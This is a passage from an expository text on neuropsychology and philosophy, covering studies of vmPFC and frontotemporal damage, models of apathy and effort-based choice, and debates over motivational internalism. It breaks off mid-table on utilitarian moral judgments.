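Frontotemporal degeneration gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and it often makes people behave inappropriately in its early stages. Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, tested whether patients still knew what such behaviour leads to. They showed 19 patients and 19 healthy people a series of actions and asked which of two consequences was more closely related to each. For ignoring an employer's requests, the right answer was a lower standard of living and the wrong one was a violent attack. Some questions covered immediate consequences and others long-term ones. In a separate test, people matched social concepts with similar meanings, such as "adventurous" and "courage".

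Five patients were selectively worse at long-term consequences than at short-term ones, and one showed the reverse. Six were selectively worse at social concepts than at long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. The world model therefore seems to contain several kinds of social knowledge that disease can damage separately, although each reverse pattern appeared in only one patient.

Brain scans of 15 of the patients suggest which regions some of this knowledge depends on. Patients who had lost relatively more tissue at the front tip of the frontal lobes did relatively worse on long-term consequences, and those who had lost relatively more at the front of the right temporal lobe did relatively worse on concepts. The frontal tip borders the vmPFC, and large vmPFC injuries often extend into it. Zahn and colleagues concluded that many patients behave badly because they no longer know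 what is appropriate, rather than because they can't suppress an urge.

In *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, Rouse, Binney and colleagues (2024) propose a different division of roles, in which the front of the temporal lobes holds social knowledge, while the orbitofrontal cortex and other frontal regions select from it, evaluate options and hold back unsuitable actions. On their account, a patient with mainly frontal damage could still know the rules but be unable to apply them. Zahn and colleagues' test is evidence against a strict version of this division, because patients only had to recognise a consequence, not restrain themselves. But choosing between two possible consequences also takes some selection, so poor answers don't prove that the knowledge is gone.

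### Unable to empathise, or unwilling?

People with vmPFC damage are often insensitive, perhaps because they can't tell what others feel or because they would rather not think about it. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose between two card decks and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. Choosing one deck meant writing about the child's feelings, and choosing the other meant describing the child's appearance.

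The 13 vmPFC patients chose the feelings deck 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with other brain damage and 37 per cent for healthy people. The researchers had expected the vmPFC patients to avoid it. In another version, participants could judge either their own reaction to a picture or another person's. All three groups chose to judge the other person's reaction about a third of the time.

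The patients were evidently as willing as anyone to think about other people's feelings, at least when an experimenter suggested it. Scheffer and colleagues did not measure how well these patients understood feelings, but relied on earlier studies in which other vmPFC patients had trouble recognising emotions. The evidence for separating ability from motivation therefore comes from comparing different patients. Healthy people found it harder to write about the child's feelings than about the child's appearance, but the patients did not. The patients may have found it easy because they did it less thoroughly.

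Patients with vmPFC damage may be less generous when helping takes effort. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 such patients chose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards, either for themselves or for someone else. They exerted less force for the other person than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere did. Damage near the midline made people less helpful, while damage further to the side made them more helpful than other patients.

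The two studies are compatible if vmPFC damage leaves people willing to consider someone else's feelings but makes them value that person's reward less. That would be a problem with valuing rather than understanding. However, the studies used different tasks and patients, and nobody has yet tested attention to feelings, accuracy and effort together in one group.

### A common currency or a cognitive map?

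Two leading theories describe what the vmPFC contributes to choice. According to the *common-currency* theory, the vmPFC puts very different rewards, such as a meal, a sum of money and a friend's approval, on a single scale so that a person can compare them. In the formula for expected value, it would supply U, or at least make one U comparable with another. Messimeris and colleagues discuss an extended version that covers fairness and other social considerations.

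According to the *cognitive-map* theory, the region contributes to the model of the world. Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the orbitofrontal cortex represents which situation a person is in, including features they can't see. A deck of cards looks the same after it has turned bad, so a player needs an internal record that the situation has changed. Without that record, they would have trouble working out P, the chance of each outcome, even if their values were normal.

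If the vmPFC provides a common currency, damage to it should disturb even simple choices between visible options. If it provides a map of hidden situations, patients should manage those choices but struggle when the right choice between the same options changes over time. Patients' unsteady preferences fit the common-currency theory better, though the effect is small and could partly reflect poor memory for earlier choices.

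Reversal learning is more closely related to the cognitive-map theory. A person learns that choosing one picture wins and choosing another loses, and then the experimenter swaps the outcomes. Messimeris and colleagues find that people with vmPFC damage usually learn the original arrangement when it is completely reliable, but have trouble after the swap.

Either theory can explain the trouble after the swap. A person who stores only a value for each picture has to revise it through experience. In the standard formula, which Manohar and colleagues also used for their betting game, each result moves the stored value part of the way towards what just happened:

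new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose the winning picture has a value of 1, the losing picture has a value of 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. After the swap, the old favourite no longer wins, and its value falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. After three failures, it still has a higher value than the other picture. A person with a map can do better by representing two situations, one for each winning picture, and switching as soon as they recognise that the situation has changed.

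On the cognitive-map theory, vmPFC damage removes the record of the two situations, so the patient has to unlearn the old value slowly. On the common-currency theory, the damage disrupts the updating of values, so the old value persists. The cognitive-map theory better explains why patients can learn the original arrangement, since a region needed for value should also be needed to learn it. It also fits the reordered-deck study, in which patients did well when they had no early preference to overcome.

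Some patients can say that a rule has changed but still not act on the change. In 1994, Edmund Rolls and colleagues reported this in people with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes, who kept responding to a picture that no longer earned a reward. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* cites similar observations of people with prefrontal damage who could explain rules and social conventions accurately but broke them anyway. If a patient says that the other picture now earns the reward, their world model includes the change in some form. Supporters of the cognitive-map theory would have to argue that the map in the vmPFC guides choices separately from the knowledge people can put into words. Supporters of the common-currency theory can say that the patient knows about the change but the old value still controls the choice.

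Trouble with reversal isn't universal either. Manohar and colleagues cite one study that found only a slight effect, and another in which only patients with damage on both sides had trouble. MJ had damage on both sides but coped well with changes in the winning colour.

### Rating a food lower but still working for it

Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, adapted the experiment in which a rat eats its fill and then has another chance to press the lever. They tested six people with vmPFC damage, a group with temporal lobe damage and a healthy group. One button delivered a sweet food in a capsule and another a savoury food. At first, participants liked both foods about equally. Then they ate as much as they could of one and returned to the buttons, knowing they would later have to eat everything they collected.

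Healthy people and people with temporal lobe damage now pressed the button for the unwanted food less often, but the vmPFC patients pressed it as often as before. Yet their ratings of how desirable the food was had fallen normally. At the start, they had also learned normally which button to press. In terms of the four steps, the food had lost value for them, but the change didn't affect what they chose.

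This is some of the clearest evidence that a person can evaluate an outcome correctly and still choose as if they hadn't. Either theory could explain it. The patients may not have used the food's new value when comparing the buttons, as the common-currency theory would suggest. Or they may not have recalled which food each button delivered, as the cognitive-map theory would suggest, and may have pressed out of habit.

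A simpler possibility is that the patients were generally inflexible, as they often are in reversal learning, rather than unable to use the food's new value. Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, point out that the machines kept delivering capsules during the final test, so healthy people could have learned to press the button for the unwanted food less after seeing that food arrive.

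Manohar and Akam suggest two ways to find out. The machines could withhold the capsules until after the test, so that participants have to rely on memory. In another version, one button could stop delivering food. If patients adjusted to the broken button but not to the unwanted food, their problem would be using a changed value. If they adjusted to neither, general inflexibility would be the more likely explanation.

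| Finding after vmPFC damage | Common-currency explanation | Cognitive-map explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less steady choices between visible options | Values are noisier or harder to compare | Patients lose an aid to consistency, such as memory for earlier choices |
| Normal learning, then trouble after a reversal | The old value doesn't update, though this leaves the normal learning unexplained | Patients can't represent the change as a new situation |
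| Lower rating for a food but no change in choice | The new value doesn't reach the comparison | The choice doesn't take account of which food will follow |
| No adjustment for a child | Being understood by a child adds no value to a clearer message | The choice doesn't take account of who the partner is |

An on-screen reminder could help distinguish the two explanations. In a reversal task, it might state which picture currently wins, and in the food task, it might show what each button delivers. The reminder should improve patients' choices if they lack part of the model of the world, because it would supply the missing information. It should help much less if they can't use values when choosing.

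Recent evidence suggests that the vmPFC may represent both values and part of the model of the world. In the brain-imaging study *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, activity in the region reflected how much reward people expected from each option and their beliefs about which option was most likely to produce a reward. This was a correlation in healthy people, so it doesn't show that the region is necessary for representing either.

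*Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* reports that medial frontal damage can make people either more or less responsive to rewards, perhaps depending on where the damage is. It suggests that the basal ganglia may calculate expected reward and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) may then adjust the influence of expected reward to suit the circumstances. In that case, a person with vmPFC damage could still find food rewarding and know that they were full, but work as hard for more as if they were hungry.

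## Which step fails in apathy?

Many apathetic patients act when prompted, but everyday cases rarely show whether the prompt triggers an action they already wanted to do or gives them a new reason to act. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared how hard patients squeezed on request with how hard they squeezed for money, and checked whether the money affected them at all.

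### On request and for money

The patients were 13 people with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides. In one task, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, they chose how hard to squeeze, and their winnings depended on their force and the sum of money on offer. The researchers recorded skin conductance at the same time. For comparison, they tested 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells and often causes apathy.

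The two groups responded similarly to the instructions and had similar skin responses to the money. But people with Parkinson's disease adjusted their grip to the sum on offer, while people with auto-activation deficit did not. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected movement from the evaluation of rewards. In terms of the four steps, the second group could still value the money but couldn't use its value to start or strengthen an action.

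The instructed task shows that the patients could vary their grip. It also makes the "new reason" explanation of prompts less plausible, since money is also a reason to squeeze but had no such effect. The sweating is weaker evidence because, as in the card game, it may show only that a person has registered how much is at stake, not that they want it. Parkinson's disease can also dull the response to reward, so matching that group doesn't prove that a response is normal.

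### KD's eye movements

KD, the man with pallidal damage whom Adam and colleagues treated with dopamine drugs, had strokes on both sides of the brain at 41. He had been exuberant and outgoing, but afterwards his friends found him boring. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. After moving flat, he never set up his music system, though he had been keen on listening to music, and he waited at home for his flatmates to come back and cook. His IQ and movements were normal, and he was not depressed.

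Adam and colleagues gave him two tasks that paid for fast eye movements. In the first, a light turned from red to amber to green, and KD had to look at a target as soon as it was green. The payment shrank with every millisecond:

reward in pence = 150 × e^(−milliseconds after green ÷ 100)

A person who waits for green typically moves about 280 milliseconds later and earns 9p. Someone who plans the movement during amber and moves 63 milliseconds after green earns 80p. But the length of amber varies from round to round, and moving before green costs 10p, so earning the large rewards requires a gamble.

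In 42 per cent of rounds, healthy people moved too early to be reacting to the green light, and half of those movements came before green. KD moved that early in only 8 per cent of rounds. The second task had no fines, which KD may have disliked in the first. A target appeared on the left or right, and moving quickly earned money on only one side. The paying side changed without warning every 10 to 14 rounds. Healthy people were 13 milliseconds faster towards the paying side, while KD was equally fast towards both.

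An hour after a single dose of levodopa, KD was 27 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side. In the traffic-light task, the proportion of his movements that were early rose from 14 per cent at the start of the session to 43 per cent at the end. The same dose had no such effects on healthy people. KD then took levodopa for months, stopped all medication for four weeks, and started ropinirole, which acts on dopamine receptors directly.

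| | Early movements | Winnings per round | Time to look at paying side | Time to look at other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 42% | 18p | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 235 ms | 236 ms |
| KD after months on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 206 ms | 242 ms |
| KD after four weeks without drugs | Close to the level before treatment | 14p | No significant difference | No significant difference |
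| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 183 ms | 208 ms |

The break from medication is the most informative part, because any benefits of practice or natural recovery should have lasted through it. On ropinirole, KD also became more talkative and found a job, and his apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range. This is much better evidence than most single cases provide, although KD did not take a placebo for comparison.

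It is less clear which step the drugs restored. Adam and colleagues describe KD as insensitive to reward, but both tasks measured movement, and nobody recorded his sweating or pupil size. He may have cared about the money as much as anyone but, like Schmidt's patients, been unable to turn that into action.

### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

Other researchers offer people a reward in return for effort and record which offers they accept. *The anatomy of apathy* points out that a person might refuse because the effort seems more costly, because the reward is less attractive, or both. In a simple model of these choices, an offer has a net value:

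net value = reward − *k* × effort²

Effort is a fraction of the person's maximum strength, and *k* is how much they mind exerting effort. Because effort is squared, doubling it quadruples the amount subtracted from the reward. The person accepts any offer worth more than zero. With a reward of 6, an effort of 0.6 and *k* = 10, the offer is worth 6 − (10 × 0.36) = 2.4, so the person accepts.

If the reward counted for half as much, the same offer would be worth 3 − 3.6 = −0.6. If *k* doubled instead, it would be worth 6 − 7.2 = −1.2. The person would refuse in both cases. The two changes also lead to the same choice on every other offer, because they give the same break-even line. With the reward's weight halved, the person breaks even when 0.5 × reward = 10 × effort², which is equivalent to reward = 20 × effort², the break-even line when *k* is doubled.

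The person with the higher *k* might refuse more consistently, since −1.2 is further below zero than −0.6. That would help tell the two people apart only if researchers knew how noisy each person's choices were. A person with double the *k* and double the noise would accept the same proportion of each offer as a person for whom reward had lost half its weight.

A third possibility is that accepting any offer subtracts a fixed amount from its value, however easy the work. This change does leave a distinct pattern. The table shows the net value of three offers after each change.

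| Change | Reward 1, effort 0.2 | Reward 6, effort 0.6 | Reward 12, effort 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Half the weight on reward | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Double *k* | 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Fixed cost of 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

The fixed penalty makes the person refuse the small, easy offer but still accept the large, hard one, while the other two changes have the opposite effect.

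To tell whether people with apathy value reward less or dislike effort more, researchers need measures that don't involve trading reward against effort. Pupils widen when people expect a reward, so pupil size can show whether a larger sum has more effect before any work begins. People can also rate how hard each squeeze feels. Researchers can also ask them to trade money against something other than effort, such as a delay. If they value reward less, they should also be less willing to wait for it, whereas a dislike of effort shouldn't affect their willingness to wait.

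They should also check that people expect to succeed, because some researchers explain apathy as weak expectations about what one's actions will achieve.

### Small rewards in Parkinson's disease

In *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* (2018), Le Heron, Plant and colleagues made such offers to 39 people with Parkinson's disease, 21 of them apathetic, and to 32 healthy people. For each offer, people saw a cartoon tree with 1 to 15 apples, each worth a penny, and a bar marking the grip force needed to collect them, from 10 to 80 per cent of their maximum. Anyone who refused an offer had to wait as long as the squeeze would have taken, so refusing did not end the task sooner. The patients did the task once on their usual dopamine medication and once after stopping it overnight.

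On medication, apathetic patients accepted about 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients. They mostly turned down small rewards, especially when the work was easy. They did not rate the squeezes as more demanding, and after accepting an offer they squeezed as hard as anyone else. They succeeded on more than 95 per cent of the offers they accepted, so a realistic fear of failing can't explain the refusals.

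Le Heron and colleagues concluded that rewards motivated these patients less, which is plausible, but their results look more like the last row of the table than the second. If every reward had counted half as much, the patients should also have turned down many offers of a large reward for hard work, yet they accepted these about as often as patients without apathy. They may have needed some minimum reward before doing anything at all. However, the stakes were tiny, and patients who wouldn't squeeze for a penny might still make an effort for something that matters more to them.

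Medication raised acceptance by about 6 percentage points in patients with and without apathy. Its effect was greatest on offers that required high effort for a high reward, and it also made patients squeeze harder than they needed to, whatever the reward. The drugs therefore made patients more willing to work but did not remove the pattern associated with apathy.

In *Amotivation associated with altered latent effort‐based decision‐making processes*, Morris, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) analysed response times as well as choices in 37 people with Alzheimer's disease, 52 with Parkinson's disease and 21 healthy people. They fitted an evidence accumulation model, in which a running total drifts towards accepting or refusing. Less motivated people started closer to refusal, which fits the idea of a fixed reluctance to act. Their totals also drifted more slowly and had to move further before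 they reached a decision. A single measure of apathy can therefore reflect several changes.

### Reward and the pupil

The best evidence that rewards can become less motivating comes from CADASIL, an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels that damages white matter, often in middle age. In *Dysfunctional effort-based decision-making underlies apathy in genetic cerebral small vessel disease*, Le Heron, Manohar and colleagues (2018) gave the apple task to 19 patients, 11 of them apathetic, and 19 healthy people. The apathetic patients refused more offers. Using a model of their choices, the researchers attributed this to a weaker response to reward rather than a stronger dislike of effort.

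The choices alone would not show conclusively which step fails, but the patients also did an eye-movement task in which a voice announced that they could win up to 0p, 10p or 50p. The pupils of apathetic patients widened less as the sum increased. People with a weaker pupil response also tended to give less weight to reward in the apple task. Both measures therefore pointed to a fault in valuing, even though they had no effort requirement in common. The apathetic patients' movements were normal in both tasks.

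In Parkinson's disease the pupil results are less consistent. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* reported that apathetic patients had a weaker pupil response to money but still moved their eyes faster for larger sums when a target signalled them to move. This resembles the effect of a prompt, but the sums changed pupil size by up to 59 per cent and eye speed by only about 4 per cent, so a difference in eye speed between the groups would have been harder to detect.

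*Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* (Muhammed, Ben Yehuda and colleagues, 2021) later tested whether the pupil response depends on having to act. The 22 patients had to look at a target in some rounds and keep their eyes still in others, for the same pay. Their pupils responded equally to money in both, which suggests that the response reflects the value of a reward rather than preparation to move.

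Greater apathy went with a weaker pupil response only when patients had to move and were on medication. That was one of four combinations of movement and medication, only eight of the patients were apathetic, and the study did not replicate the earlier finding that medication strengthens the pupil response. Muhammed and colleagues warn against reading much into the pattern.

### When dopamine drugs don't help

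Depression complicates the effect of dopamine further. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025) gave a shorter apple task to 62 people with Parkinson's disease, half of them depressed, as well as to people with only depression and to healthy people. They fitted a model with separate weights for reward and effort and a general tendency to accept. The model fitted best when effort wasn't squared, but a low weight on reward is still hard to tell from a high weight on effort, because both can produce the same line between accepted and refused offers.

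People with both Parkinson's disease and depression gave less weight to reward than any other group, but about the same weight to effort. Medication increased the weight on reward in Parkinson's patients without depression, but had no clear effect in those with depression. Adjusting for antidepressant use did not change this result.

In Le Heron's study, by contrast, medication helped both apathetic and motivated patients. Costello and colleagues' depressed patients were also more apathetic, so they overlap with Le Heron's apathetic patients, but the two groups are not the same. Dopamine may increase drive only in patients whose circuits for evaluating rewards still work.

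Dopamine also affects effort for small rewards. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes unmedicated patients with early Parkinson's disease who gripped less hard than healthy people, particularly for small sums. The effect was stronger in those who had lost more dopamine terminals in the putamen.

Treatment trials have had similarly mixed results. According to Le Heron and colleagues, one trial found that the dopamine drug piribedil reduced apathy in patients who had undergone deep brain stimulation, a treatment after which doctors often reduce dopamine medication. Another trial, of rotigotine, found no significant benefit for apathy. Muhammed and colleagues mention a proposal that there are two kinds of apathy in Parkinson's disease, only one of which responds to dopamine. KD's apathy clearly responded to dopamine, but a stroke had caused it, and a scan showed that the dopamine fibres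 to his striatum were intact.

### When effort costs more

Apathy in otherwise healthy people often looks different from auto-activation deficit. In one of Bonnelle and colleagues' experiments, 50 volunteers squeezed a grip for 10p or £1. The more apathetic ones squeezed less hard overall, but increased their force by a larger percentage for the higher sum. People with auto-activation deficit hardly distinguished between sums, so the volunteers' apathy was not just a milder form of that condition.

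In a second experiment, Bonnelle and colleagues looked for each volunteer's *indifference point*, the effort they would accept half the time for a given reward. They linked apathy to a stronger aversion to effort when the reward was small. But an indifference point marks the boundary between accepting and refusing, so it can't by itself distinguish a stronger aversion to effort from a weaker attraction to reward. And because the effect appeared mainly with small rewards, it could again be a fixed reluctance to start.

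*Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* provides more direct evidence because it studied decisions between everyday activities, which are closer to the choices that apathetic people struggle with than squeezing for pennies. More apathetic people gave extra weight to an activity's effort, even after the researchers accounted for impulsivity or depressive symptoms. Effort also slowed the build-up of evidence more in these people than in less apathetic people. Their apathy was relatively mild, which may explain why the result differs from that of an earlier study, in which apathy slowed decisions generally.

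### Liking and wanting

Some apathetic patients, like the woman who loved the cinema when her daughter took her, enjoy things they no longer seek out. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure of receiving a reward, from "wanting", the pull of a reward, or a sign of one, on behaviour. They use quotation marks because both processes can occur without conscious feelings of pleasure or desire.

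Berridge and Robinson based the distinction largely on experiments with rats. A rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one, so researchers can measure liking without making the animal work for food. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in their striatum stopped eating and had to be fed by tube, but they still licked their lips at sugar as healthy rats do.

Mice that can't make dopamine provide the clearest case. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred them with a genetic change that stops their dopamine cells from producing it. Without regular levodopa, they hardly move and starve within weeks of birth, even with food in reach. Cannon and Palmiter reported in 2003 that these mice still preferred sweetened water to plain water. In 2005, Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues used caffeine to get some of them moving and trained them to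 find food in a maze. When these mice later received levodopa, they showed that they had learned where the food was.

The mice could therefore learn about the world and prefer one taste to another without dopamine, but they didn't seek out the food they needed. This is close to a case of losing wanting while keeping a world model. However, the mice also had severe trouble moving, which may have contributed to their starvation.

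The distinction between wanting and liking fits KD fairly well, since dopamine drugs revived his pursuit of rewards, though nobody tested whether he still felt pleasure. It fits apathy in Parkinson's disease less well. If that apathy were only a loss of dopamine-driven wanting, medication should have corrected the patients' refusal of small rewards, but in Le Heron's study it didn't. Liking and wanting may also fail together. Costello and colleagues found that people who reported less interest and pleasure gave less weight to reward, though their questionnaire covered motivation as well as enjoyment.

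A patient who can still feel pleasure may have lost part of evaluation. Evaluation requires giving weight to a reward before it arrives, which is closer to wanting the reward than to liking it.

### A will to persevere

In a 2013 study, Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the cingulate cortex of two people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains to help doctors find the source of their seizures. When the current reached the middle part of the anterior cingulate, both had bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat. They felt that a challenge was coming and that they were determined to overcome it. One compared the feeling to driving towards a storm and having to push on. Neither felt this when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, or when they stimulated sites a few millimetres away.

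The feeling is almost the reverse of what Damasio's patient L described after her cingulate stroke, when she had no desire to speak or move. Because the feeling was not about any particular reward, the current seems to have made the patients ready to keep going without making one outcome more attractive than another. This supports treating persistence as a separate step from valuing. However, the patients had no difficult task to do, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have worked harder or longer. Current also affects distant regions connected to the stimulated site, and the evidence comes from only two people.

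### Which kinds of apathy leave evaluation intact?

Apathy evidently has more than one mechanism. Auto-activation deficit after damage to the striatum and globus pallidus is the best candidate for apathy with intact evaluation, because the patients' bodies responded to the money even when it did not affect how hard they gripped. Researchers could test this by asking the same patients to choose between two sums that require no effort to obtain, and prompting them to answer. If they reliably chose the larger sum, its value would still be influencing their choices, and the failure would lie between choosing and acting.

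A fixed reluctance to act could also leave evaluation intact, because the person may rank outcomes normally but need a larger reward before acting. Overweighting effort changes evaluation only partly. The person values the outcome as before but gives too much weight to the effort of reaching it, and so evaluates the whole action differently.

In apathetic people with CADASIL, and probably in people with both Parkinson's disease and depression, evaluation is weaker. They understood the offers well enough to respond to changes in reward and effort, but a larger reward made less difference to them. Prompting such a patient may still work, but the prompt would have to supply some of the motivation that the reward no longer provides.

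## Can someone judge an act wrong and feel no pull to avoid it?

Some apathetic people understand an offer well but are hardly moved by it. Many philosophers think that moral judgments can't leave a person unmoved in this way. *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) describes two friends who debate whether people in their position ought to give to charity. One eventually agrees that they ought to, but turns out to have no motivation to give, so her friend may start to doubt that she meant it.

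*Motivational internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act right or wrong brings some motivation with it. If it is true, the friend's doubt is reasonable. *Externalists* hold that the motivation comes from something separate, such as a desire to do the right thing, which a person could lack. Adina Roskies, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that people with vmPFC damage are evidence for externalism.

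### Which internalism do the patients threaten?

Internalists accept that people sometimes do what they think is wrong. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* describes the motivation that comes with a moral judgment as "defeasible", meaning that something else can outweigh it. A person may think it wrong to lie, feel reluctant, and lie anyway. Internalists disagree about how closely judgment and motivation are linked.

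| Version | Claim | What a completely unmoved patient would mean for it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Anyone who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it | It is false, provided the patient's judgment is genuine |
| Weak | Anyone who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it, or is being irrational | It survives if the patient is irrational |
| In normal conditions | Anyone with a normal mind who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it | It survives, because brain damage is not a normal condition |

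Roskies argued that the patients disprove the strong version of internalism, which makes a real claim, and that weaker versions are not interesting enough to defend. Her criticism of weaker versions is fair if "normal" people are defined as those whose moral judgments motivate them, because it is then true by definition that moral judgments motivate normal people. It is less fair to the weak version that the philosopher Michael Smith defended in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which holds that someone unmoved by their own moral judgment is making a mistake in practical reasoning. Externalists deny this. Evidence from the patients can't settle that disagreement, since both sides can accept that the patients are unmoved.

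### Roskies's argument

Against the strong version, the argument goes as follows:

1. If strong internalism is true, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
2. People who suffer vmPFC damage as adults make sincere moral judgments.
3. They have no motivation to act on those judgments.
4. Strong internalism is therefore false.

EVR and similar patients answer moral questions much as healthy people do, which is the evidence for the second premise. EVR reached stage 4/5 on Saver's test of moral reasoning. The evidence for the third premise is the patients' conduct and their lack of skin responses to disturbing pictures.

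The third premise requires the motivation to be entirely absent, because internalists accept that it can be weak. A missing skin response doesn't establish that the motivation is absent. People return borrowed books because they think they should, and few of them sweat when they do it. Patients who don't sweat before drawing from a bad deck still avoid that deck for a while after a large loss, so they can have some motivation without the bodily response.

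In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies proposed that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, and that damage in adulthood cuts the pathway by which moral thoughts normally activate emotion and motivation. This would explain how the patients could keep their moral beliefs but lose the motivation to act on them. She compared them to people with hippocampal damage, who have trouble forming new memories but still believe their old ones. Her model also fits the poor moral reasoning of the two people injured in infancy. If an injury can cut the link between moral belief and motivation, the link depends on how human brains are wired, and a person could judge an act wrong without feeling motivated to avoid it.

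### Do the patients believe what they say?

The philosopher Michael Cholbi accepted that the patients understand moral concepts and reason well, but he doubted that they hold the moral beliefs they express. He argued that good moral reasoning requires only conditional beliefs, such as "if enslaving people is wrong, so is selling them". Someone can reason from this belief without believing that enslaving people is wrong.

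Roskies answered that no one can conclude from a conditional alone that selling people is wrong. A person must also believe that enslaving them is wrong. Since the patients give the same answers as healthy people, they must be using the same premises, and Cholbi would have to explain why these count as beliefs in everyone else but only as suppositions in the patients.

Cholbi also argued that the patients' behaviour and lack of emotion outweigh their words, because a person who believes something characteristically acts like it. Roskies replied that if believers must always be motivated, Cholbi has assumed the internalism he set out to defend, and if they are only usually motivated, the patients can be an exception. This is a good reply to the general principle, but behaviour is still some evidence of what someone believes. Even without a theory of moral judgment, people often conclude that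 a friend who praises exercise but never does any doesn't really believe in it.

His most unusual argument was that the patients are poor at working out what other people think, so their reports of their own beliefs are unreliable too. Roskies pointed out that they pass the standard tests of understanding that another person can hold a false belief. They do fail a test of noticing social blunders, but that test also requires sensing how the blunder made someone feel. And knowing one's own beliefs doesn't depend on attributing the same beliefs to others. The mathematician Fermat knew that he believed his last theorem, though he would have had no grounds for attributing that belief to anyone else.

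A more familiar doubt is whether the patients mean what they say. The philosopher R. M. Hare noted that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, calling an act wrong when they mean only that others call it wrong. The retired teacher who described a nephew's death as "quite tragic" may have used "tragic" this way. Cholbi did not think the patients were doing this. Roskies added that patients who wanted to seem conventional in the laboratory would presumably also behave conventionally there, and they often don't. That is evidence against pretence, but a patient could repeat other people's standards without trying to seem conventional.

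### Are they really unmotivated?

Other critics accept that the patients make moral judgments but question whether they lack the motivation to act on them. Bruni (2012), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions and motivational internalism*, argued that nothing so far proves that the patients lack moral motivation. People also follow moral rules for other reasons, such as fear of embarrassment. A patient who breaks a rule may have lost one of those reasons, or may have a stronger desire to do something else. Bruni also denied that the patients' behaviour is immoral. EVR's worst decisions support this point. Investing with a dubious partner and marrying in haste were foolish, but he need not have thought them wrong. Stephanie Leary, in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017), also disputed Roskies's reading of the neuropsychological evidence.

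Experiments with money suggest that vmPFC patients do respond to some moral considerations. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Messimeris and colleagues report that in early studies vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people, giving up money rather than accepting bad treatment. Later results conflict. One study found the higher rejection rate only when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, and in another the patients accepted unfair offers more readily than healthy people.

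When the patients were the ones who could be unfair, they often gave less to strangers, even to people who were suffering, and returned less to a partner who had trusted them with money. Yet in one study they were more willing to contribute to a shared pot. Patients who keep the money are counterexamples to internalism only if they think keeping it is wrong, so researchers would also have to ask them whether they do.

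Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggested in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"* that the patients may be motivated. They also argued that the tests may capture only judgments about other people. EVR's moral interview, for example, asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. A patient might know that people shouldn't interrupt but never think, in the middle of a meeting, "I shouldn't interrupt now". The patient would then not have made the judgment that was supposed to motivate them.

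Roskies's disconnection model doesn't rule out the possibility that a patient who interrupts never thinks that interrupting is wrong, because a patient who has that thought and doesn't care will also interrupt. Eslinger and Damasio did ask EVR whether he himself would steal, but the theft was imaginary, with no money in front of him.

The patients' failures extend well beyond morality. EVR needed two hours to get ready for work, and on some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, argued that internalism should therefore cover every judgment about what one ought to do, all things considered, including judgments about one's own interests. She thinks the patients show that philosophers have phrased internalism badly, not that it is false. But EVR would be a counterexample to the broader version too if he judged that, all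 things considered, he ought to leave for work and had no inclination to leave.

### Pushing one person to save five

Roskies also assumes that the patients' moral judgments are normal. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) cast doubt on this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They gave 50 short scenarios to six people with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 people with other brain damage and 12 healthy people. Each scenario ended with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?"

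The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 scenarios with no moral content. The other 32 scenarios were moral dilemmas, which the researchers divided by how directly the act harmed someone and how much the comparison groups agreed about it.

| Kind of dilemma | Number | Example | How the vmPFC patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
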